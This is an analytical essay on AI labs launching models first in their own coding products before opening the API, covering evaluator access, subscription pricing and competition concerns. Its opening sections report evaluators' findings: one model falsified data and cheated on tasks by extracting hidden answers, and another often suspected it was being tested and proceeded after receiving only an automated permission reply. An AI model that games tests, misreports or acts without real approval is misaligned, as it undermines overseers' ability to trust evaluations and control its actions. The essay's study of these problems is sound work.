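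Apollo has acknowledged that such short periods limit what it can conclude. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. It had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. Astra behaved much better than Sol, which had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the welfare task. But in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 51 per cent at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often suspected a test.

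The UK AI Security Institute had enough access to Astra to build a new test of whether the model would attack outside software projects, and to read its raw reasoning. In some runs, Astra asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised the message as automated. A tester who saw only Astra's actions might have thought it had misunderstood.

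METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the fullest list of what an evaluator received. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version through the API, along with the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Someone testing in Codex would not have most of this. METR needed it because it was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes half the time, and Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

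The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR (2026) regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Someone who saw only whether Sol passed each task would have reported the highest figure without knowing about the cheating.

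Even generous API access has limits. METR worried that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the lab's monitoring, and said checking this would require deep access to the lab's internal systems. OpenAI later allowed something similar when METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring.

### How long everyone else waits

Unlike invited evaluators, independent benchmarkers can't start work until the API opens. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) reported the launch on 5 February and noted that there was no API access yet. Vals AI's *GPT 5.3 Codex*, a page of results from a company that compares models, gives the release date as 24 February. For Vals AI, the model was in effect unavailable for its first nineteen days, and results would take longer because the tests themselves take time.

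GPT-5 Pro suggests that the lack of an API was what held testers up, since Epoch had a result from its usual software within about a week of the API opening. But opening the API sooner would not always bring results sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation's limited capacity can delay its measurements for some time after a release, or lead it to skip a model.

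A one-day delay, as with GPT-5.5, barely affects outside evaluators. A nineteen-day delay is more serious for a model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity and had already given to every paying Codex user. During that time, OpenAI chose which test results the public saw, and the people best able to check them could use the model only through the product. Outside tests finished in those weeks could also have informed the decision to open the API.

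### Giving the access back

A lab can give outside researchers API access while keeping the API closed to the public. The technical obstacle is small, since at least one of OpenAI's early-access partners ran GPT-5.5 in its own harness before launch. If researchers got access on the first day of the product-only stage, they could test the model while the lab monitored its own users. A four-week stage would give them the 20 business days that the EU code recommends, without delaying subscribers' access.

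This could not replace testing before release. Anyone with a subscription can use the model from the first day of the stage, so a bad result could keep the API closed or lead to a rollback but could not prevent harm done before then. For the most dangerous abilities, evaluators need their 20 days before anyone else outside the lab has the model.

The research API should offer a pinned version, which the lab promises not to change and keeps available for several months so that others can repeat the work. The lab should also tell testers how that version differs from the one in its product. SecureBio planned to test GPT-5.5 again after launch because the versions it had received differed slightly from the final one. A lab could make such repeat tests routine and pay for the computing.

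Testers also need to reproduce the product. METR received a guide to the Codex harness, which is a good example of what labs can share, and there is little reason to reserve it for one organisation. With the lab's instructions, tools and memory settings, any tester could run the same tasks in a plain harness and in something close to Codex, and report both results. Any differences would also help the lab, as a first sign of how the model may behave once it can run in thousands of other harnesses.

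Publication is harder to arrange. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The same terms applied to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

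A better contract would put the informal understanding in writing. The lab could remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not judgements about risk. It would have to reply within, say, ten working days, and the evaluator could disclose that something had been removed. This would matter most when the findings were bad, which is when an informal understanding is most likely to fail.

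Money and future access put pressure on evaluators too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though labs give it access and free tokens. METR also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement, which is possible only once the public can use them. An evaluator that depends on invitations may hesitate to publish something that could keep it from being invited again. A lab could reduce that worry by publishing its criteria for access and letting an outside panel choose some of the testers.

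Testers also need legal protection, because testing for dangerous behaviour can look exactly like misuse. To check whether a model will write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware, and OpenAI may suspend an account or a whole organisation for that. The lab should promise in writing not to ban or sue testers who stay within agreed limits, such as attacking only their own systems and reporting serious jailbreaks privately first. OpenAI already runs a bug bounty that invites a selected group to attack its biological safeguards by looking for a single jailbreak that defeats a whole series of challenges. A research API would need to permit many other kinds of test.

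### What a lab can say against it

Labs reasonably object that anyone who can pass as a tester could get the same access. An attacker who stole an evaluator's key to a model that refuses less would have a more dangerous tool than any subscriber has. Competitors could use raw reasoning to train their own models. In April 2026 Transformer reported a White House official's claim that China was copying American models on an "industrial scale" by this kind of method. Evaluators can also do harm by accident, for instance by publishing a jailbreak before the lab has fixed it.

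These dangers come mostly from a few kinds of access that most testers don't need. A mathematics benchmark doesn't require a model that will help with malware, and nor does a study of whether an agent deletes files. A lab could match the access to the test:

| Testers | What they would get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and benchmarkers | The pinned model with its ordinary safeguards, and the harness guide | A verified organisation and a spending limit |
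| Specialists in AI misbehaviour | Raw reasoning as well | Named staff and a contract against sharing it |
| Government institutes and a few expert groups | Versions that refuse less, and the final safeguards to attack | Access only from approved networks, starting before release |

OpenAI already imposes conditions much like the strictest of these on GPT-6 Cyber customers. If it can let security companies use that model for their own work, it can probably let a similar number of evaluators test a model.

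With ordinary safeguards, research access adds little danger to a first-party stage. A few dozen known groups with spending limits are easier to monitor than millions of subscribers, and they have reputations to lose. Although a lab could reasonably refuse a stranger the unrestricted model, it would have a much weaker case for refusing a university the version that anyone could already pay to use in Codex.

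## Testing the commercial explanation

OpenAI has described some of its delayed API releases as a safety measure. But a lab can also win customers by making its own product the only place to use its newest model. It might also delay an API release because it is short of computing capacity or hasn't finished the API version. A lab would run a first-party stage differently depending on which of these reasons it had.

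| | Safety | Commercial advantage | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | Longer for more dangerous models, ending when safeguards are ready | Longer when the model is well ahead of rival models | Ends when hardware arrives or engineers finish |
| Safeguards added before the API opens | New ones, for risks specific to the API | Few, or ones the lab already had | None needed |
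| Rival harnesses | Shut out unless they have comparable protections | Shut out however safe they are | Let in, up to a certain volume |
| Early access for partners | Companies the lab can vet and monitor, even competitors | Companies that don't compete with the lab's products | A few, with little traffic |
| Published findings | Faults found among the first users, and what the lab changed | Sales and benchmark scores | Problems with capacity or compatibility |

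The length of the delay is a poor test, because the models customers want most are often the most dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at operating a computer, and was also the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Both the safety and the commercial explanation would predict a long delay for it. How a lab treats its competitors is a better test, since a safety team has no reason to exclude a competitor whose product is as well protected as the lab's own.

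### How a lab could gain

A lab's lead over other labs doesn't last long, so a few weeks of exclusive use could be valuable. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each typically stays in that group for only a few months. If a lead lasts 90 days, a nineteen-day head start covers about a fifth of it, and a one-day head start about 1 per cent.

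Subscription prices give the lab a more lasting advantage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it reached their weekly limits, then worked out what the same tokens would have cost through the API. TechSpot (2026) reported the results, along with how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before each plan starts to lose money. Codesota (2026) lists the maximum value of each of the six plans.

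| Plan | Monthly price | Maximum use, at API prices | Share of allowance at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | About 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% |

In every row, the lab breaks even when a subscriber uses about four dollars' worth of tokens for each dollar of the subscription. SemiAnalysis therefore seems to have assumed that serving a token costs the lab about a quarter of its API price.

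Suppose a programmer on a $200 plan uses $1,000 worth of tokens in a month. On that assumption, the lab spends $250 and loses $50. A rival company that also charges $200 for its coding agent but buys the same tokens at list price loses $800. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and many subscribers use far less, but heavy use is not unusual among programmers. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, estimated that he had used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two plans costing $200 in total, and described his use as only moderately heavy.

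Labs have this price advantage with or without a first-party stage, so a lab that wanted to undercut Cursor wouldn't need to delay its API. The advantage also doesn't apply to every customer. Willison found that by April 2026 both labs were charging enterprise customers API prices for using their agents. Exclusive access to a new model might matter more for those customers, because the lab's own agent is no longer much cheaper to use.

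A lab also gains data. *AI agents*, the French competition authority's summary of a July 2026 opinion, warns that companies that own several stages of the business have usage data that "competitors cannot reasonably replicate". The records of approvals and interruptions that help the safety team during a first-party stage can also help the product team make Codex better than its rivals.

Habits and integrations can then make it harder to leave. To switch agents, a company has to redo some of the work of writing instructions, connecting internal systems and scheduling regular tasks. The Autorité also noted that agents which keep a user's history become more personal and harder to replace. However, the full opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), found that people and businesses often use several agents at once, which limits lock-in. Willison, for example, was paying for both Claude and ChatGPT.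 Some companies have switched models completely. TechSpot reported that Lindy, an AI assistant startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to the open model DeepSeek V4 and said it saved millions of dollars.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

The clearest dispute over rival harnesses was about subscriptions. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use in outside agents such as OpenClaw. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people could still run Claude in those tools by paying API prices or buying "extra usage". Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

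OpenClaw use was costly for Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reported that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use between $1,000 and $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explained that Claude Code arranges its requests so that Anthropic's servers can reuse earlier work. OpenClaw often didn't do this, so the same task cost Anthropic more.

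Anthropic's next plan was harder to justify on those grounds. In May it said that from 15 June each subscription would include a separate monthly credit, worth $20 to $200 on the individual plans, for outside agents and automated use. According to the company that makes the Zed code editor, someone who ran Claude Code inside Zed would draw on this credit, while someone who ran it in Anthropic's own terminal program would keep the much larger ordinary allowance. Claude Code was doing the work in both cases, so inefficient rival software can't explain the difference. But the plan also moved Claude Code's own automated mode to the credit, so it wasn't aimed only at rivals. Theo Browne, a developer who makes videos about programming, estimated that people who used their subscriptions in outside tools would get 25 times less use.

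Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that use through outside apps still counted toward ordinary subscription limits. Three weeks later, however, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Junaid, 2026) reported that Pi, an independent coding agent, showed users a warning that Anthropic would bill them per token. The two statements may refer to different ways of connecting to Claude. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans.

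The dispute shows that a lab under pressure on costs may favour its own products, and that its stated reason may explain only part of the policy. It doesn't show that labs disguise commercial decisions as safety ones, because Anthropic didn't present any of this as a safety measure and the same models remained available through its API.

OpenAI, by contrast, let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw and other outside tools. Willison thought OpenAI, which had recently hired OpenClaw's creator, had seen "an opportunity for an easy karma win". By SemiAnalysis's figures, OpenAI was subsidising heavy users even more than Anthropic was, so it was accepting large potential losses on people who might never open Codex. That would be an odd choice for a company trying to tie customers to its harness. It makes more commercial sense as an attempt to win subscribers from Anthropic and keep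 them using OpenAI's models in whatever software they prefer.

### Who had the models early

OpenAI included competitors in the early testing of GPT-5.5, though it could have left them out if it had wanted to keep the model from them. Cursor was one of nearly 200 early-access partners. In the launch announcement, its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model stayed on task for longer than GPT-5.4, which mattered for "the complex, long-running work our users delegate to Cursor". Early access let Cursor prepare for the release, and the API opened a day after the launch, so Codex had little time to win over Cursor's customers.

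OpenAI also gave the model a context window of 1 million tokens in the API, compared with 400,000 in Codex. That would be a strange decision if the main aim were to make Codex the best place to use the model.

GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case because developers waited nineteen days for the API. But the model didn't remain exclusive to OpenAI's products for all that time. Four days after the Codex launch, on 9 February, GitHub (2026) began offering it to paying Copilot customers, who could use it in Copilot's coding agent, a competitor to Codex.

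Copilot's early access is evidence against the strictest versions of both the commercial and the safety explanation, because OpenAI gave the model to a competing product and didn't require that product's users to work in OpenAI's harness. A looser version of either explanation could still be true. OpenAI could have agreed on monitoring with one large company much more easily than with thousands of developers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is also a major OpenAI shareholder, so OpenAI may treat Copilot differently from independent competitors.

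OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. Cognition put the model into Devin, another competitor to Codex, on launch day, while ordinary ChatGPT subscribers were still waiting. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Jane Street, a trading firm, also gave OpenAI feedback from their own tests. OpenAI didn't release Astra first through its own agent products, but the release shows that it was willing to give a rival agent its best model before most of its own customers had access.

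Early access for some competitors doesn't make the competition fair for the rest. A small company that OpenAI leaves out has to compete with both Codex and the rivals OpenAI has chosen. Partners, like invited evaluators, may be reluctant to criticise the lab. Their praise is also good publicity, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to invite them. Partner access means OpenAI isn't simply keeping its best model to itself, but OpenAI still has considerable power over who gets it first.

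### Capacity, safeguards and findings

Practical limits best explain the small initial release of Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, and OpenAI's announcement made this plain. OpenAI ran the model on special hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras and offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in Codex as a research preview. It set a separate usage limit that could change with demand, and gave a few "design partners" API access to learn how developers wanted to use the model.

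A general shortage of computing capacity is a less convincing reason to launch other models in Codex first. A heavy subscriber may pay the lab a small fraction of what an API customer pays for the same tokens, so a lab short of capacity and interested in immediate profit should serve the API first. However, the lab can tighten subscription limits at short notice, while an outside company that has built a service on the API needs a more dependable supply.

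Unfinished work better explains some of the delays, such as the eight-day wait for GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI published API prices for GPT-5.5 on launch day, so most of the commercial preparation was presumably done and mainly the safeguards remained. This fits the safety explanation better than a plan to use the one-day delay to win customers.

Published findings give the safety explanation less support. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 launch post to say that the system card now covers more safeguards, but the update doesn't mention anything the company learned from people using the model in Codex. After a single day, there may have been little to report. A longer stage should produce findings, even if only that a particular fault didn't appear in a stated number of sessions. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was learning from its users during the wait or building safeguards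 it had already planned.

No single explanation fits every release. Unfinished technical work explains the API delay for GPT-5-Codex, and preparing safeguards probably explains the one for GPT-5.5. Safety is a reasonable explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model brought a large increase in hacking ability, though OpenAI also stood to gain from the delay. The reason for delaying GPT-5.2-Codex remains unclear, since the nearly equal GPT-5.2 was already in the API and waiting offered little protection or competitive advantage.

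### Cursor and the competition authorities

Cursor depends on companies that compete with it. Willison cites an August 2025 report that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic has since built a large business selling Claude Code directly to programmers, and Willison thinks the labs have realised that they can earn more by cutting out the middlemen. He thinks this is why Cursor is investing in its own models.

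Cursor has nonetheless kept growing. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Cursor*, a page that tracks public figures, lists reported annualised revenue of $4 billion for Cursor and more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code, though the two figures may come from different months. Profit is a better test than revenue of whether the labs' prices are hurting Cursor, because a company that matches a subsidised rival's prices may gain customers and lose money on each of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* reported that Cursor's consumer subscriptions had negative margins, while its business plans were profitable.

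The Autorité has examined these questions in more detail than the OECD. It estimated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the worldwide market for AI agents in May 2026. It also found that companies that build agents on someone else's model can become dependent on the supplier, especially when they use the model through an API. These companies have to accept the supplier's prices and release dates, whereas a developer that downloads an open model can keep running it.

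Most of the Autorité's warnings about companies favouring their own services concern situations other than Cursor's, such as an agent steering shoppers towards certain websites, or a technology company building its agent into a messaging app that rivals also need. Closer to Cursor's problem is its warning that companies active at several stages of the business could come to set prices for their agents that drive competitors out. It presented this as a future risk, did not accuse any lab of breaking the law, and left open what it might decide in a later case. It asked such companies to make their services work with outside agents and to let users move their data.

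The OECD also reached a mixed conclusion, finding lively competition among model developers but lasting risks elsewhere in the industry. Competition among developers matters for a first-party stage because a company excluded from one lab's model can turn to another's. One lab's delay does much less harm when there are eight strong developers than when there are two, provided the others don't delay their APIs at the same time.

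### Selling the harness

OpenAI's Agents API, which lets outside developers build on the Codex harness, makes it harder to separate monitoring from dependence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), customers pay only for the tokens and tools their agents use.

Better monitoring is a plausible benefit. Anthropic had trouble joining separate API requests into sessions, but OpenAI manages each Agents API session from start to finish. A monitor with access to the full record could follow an agent that spends hours on one task or gives parts of it to other agents.

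The same arrangement makes it harder for customers to leave. OpenAI's developer guide, *Agents API*, explains that OpenAI stores each session's state so that an agent can continue later. The service does not offer zero data retention, even to customers who use their own sandbox. A company that wanted to move to Anthropic could take its files and many of its tools, but it would have to replace OpenAI's system for managing sessions and retest its agents.

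Customers may accept this because the harness works well. Ciridae said that after it adopted the Agents API, its score on its own evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and its agents responded four times faster. OpenAI chose to feature Ciridae, so these results may not be typical. If they are, companies could come to depend on OpenAI because its product is better, which is how competition is supposed to work.

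OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, so customers can study it and are less dependent on it than they would be if it were secret. But the Substack writer rickhigh points out that the two settings behind GPT-5.6 Sol's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 are part of OpenAI's paid API, not the published code. A company that copied the harness could still lose some performance when it switched models.

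OpenAI could keep most of the monitoring benefit while making customers less dependent on it. It could let them export complete sessions in a format that other harnesses can read. OpenAI could still monitor the original sessions, so it would need a reason other than monitoring to refuse. It could also offer customer-controlled storage, as it does with Private Safety Processing elsewhere in its API.

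The Agents API also offers a new way to test whether OpenAI restricts a model for safety or commercial reasons. The next time OpenAI wants to keep a model inside a harness it controls, it could release the model to Agents API customers on the same day as Codex users, since those customers would also be using OpenAI's harness and OpenAI could require the same checks on risky actions. Doing so would support the safety explanation. If OpenAI excluded them while giving Codex subscribers access, it would have to explain what danger their products posed that its own did not.

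### What the motive can't settle

If an internal email surfaced in which an OpenAI manager admitted that the wait for GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to sell subscriptions, it would damage OpenAI's credibility, but it wouldn't change how many attackers the wait had kept from automating the model. Nor would a sincere wish to prevent harm have made the wait for GPT-5.2-Codex any more useful.

Companies often make money from things that also make people safer. OpenAI's Auto-review protects users from agents that exceed their instructions, and it probably also makes Codex easier to sell to cautious businesses. Its measured effect on misbehaviour is the same whichever reason mattered more to OpenAI. Judging a first-party stage means comparing it with what would have happened if the lab had opened the API at once or used something less restrictive, such as capped API accounts.

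Motive matters more for predicting what a lab will do when safety and profit conflict. A lab might find no serious faults after a week but keep the API closed because subscriptions are selling well. It might find a serious fault in Codex and hesitate to withdraw the model from paying users. It might open the API before its safeguards are ready because a competitor has just released something better. In each case, a lab that cares mostly about sales will tend to make the more dangerous or restrictive choice, even if its previous stage worked well.

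A lab also gains more from delaying API access than it used to. When most of its revenue came from the API, closing it for three weeks was expensive, so its willingness to do so was some evidence that it was sincere about safety. Willison argues that API revenue is becoming less important as labs sell more of their own agents. If customers respond to a closed API by subscribing to Codex, the lab may lose little or even earn more, which makes the delay much weaker evidence of sincerity.

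### Disclosures that would distinguish the explanations

Launch posts usually give too little information to separate the three explanations. A lab could publish the following, or give the commercially sensitive parts to an independent auditor:

- The date on which the API version was technically ready, and a list of what remained to be done. If nothing remained and the API stayed closed, neither unfinished engineering nor unfinished safeguards can explain the rest of the delay.
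- The condition for opening the API, written down before the launch. A limit on serious faults would point to safety, and a date by which new servers would arrive would point to capacity. An outsider should hold a copy from the start.
- Each safeguard that the API lacked on launch day, with the date the lab added it. It should also say whether the API had already used that safeguard for an earlier model.
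- The companies with early access, whether they could serve their own customers, and what protections the lab required of them. The most revealing part would be the lab's reasons for refusing competitors that offered the same protections.
- The faults the lab found during the stage, and what it changed as a result. The report should include the number of sessions monitored.
- The computing capacity available for the model, and how much of it subscribers and early partners used. A lab that pleads a shortage while advertising higher limits in its own product would have some explaining to do.
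- Who could use the data from the stage, and for what. Access limited to the safety team would support the lab's stated purpose better than immediate use in training the next version of its agent.
- The lab's internal forecasts of new subscriptions during the wait, and how many customers came from competing products. Few labs would publish these figures, but a competition authority could demand them in an investigation.
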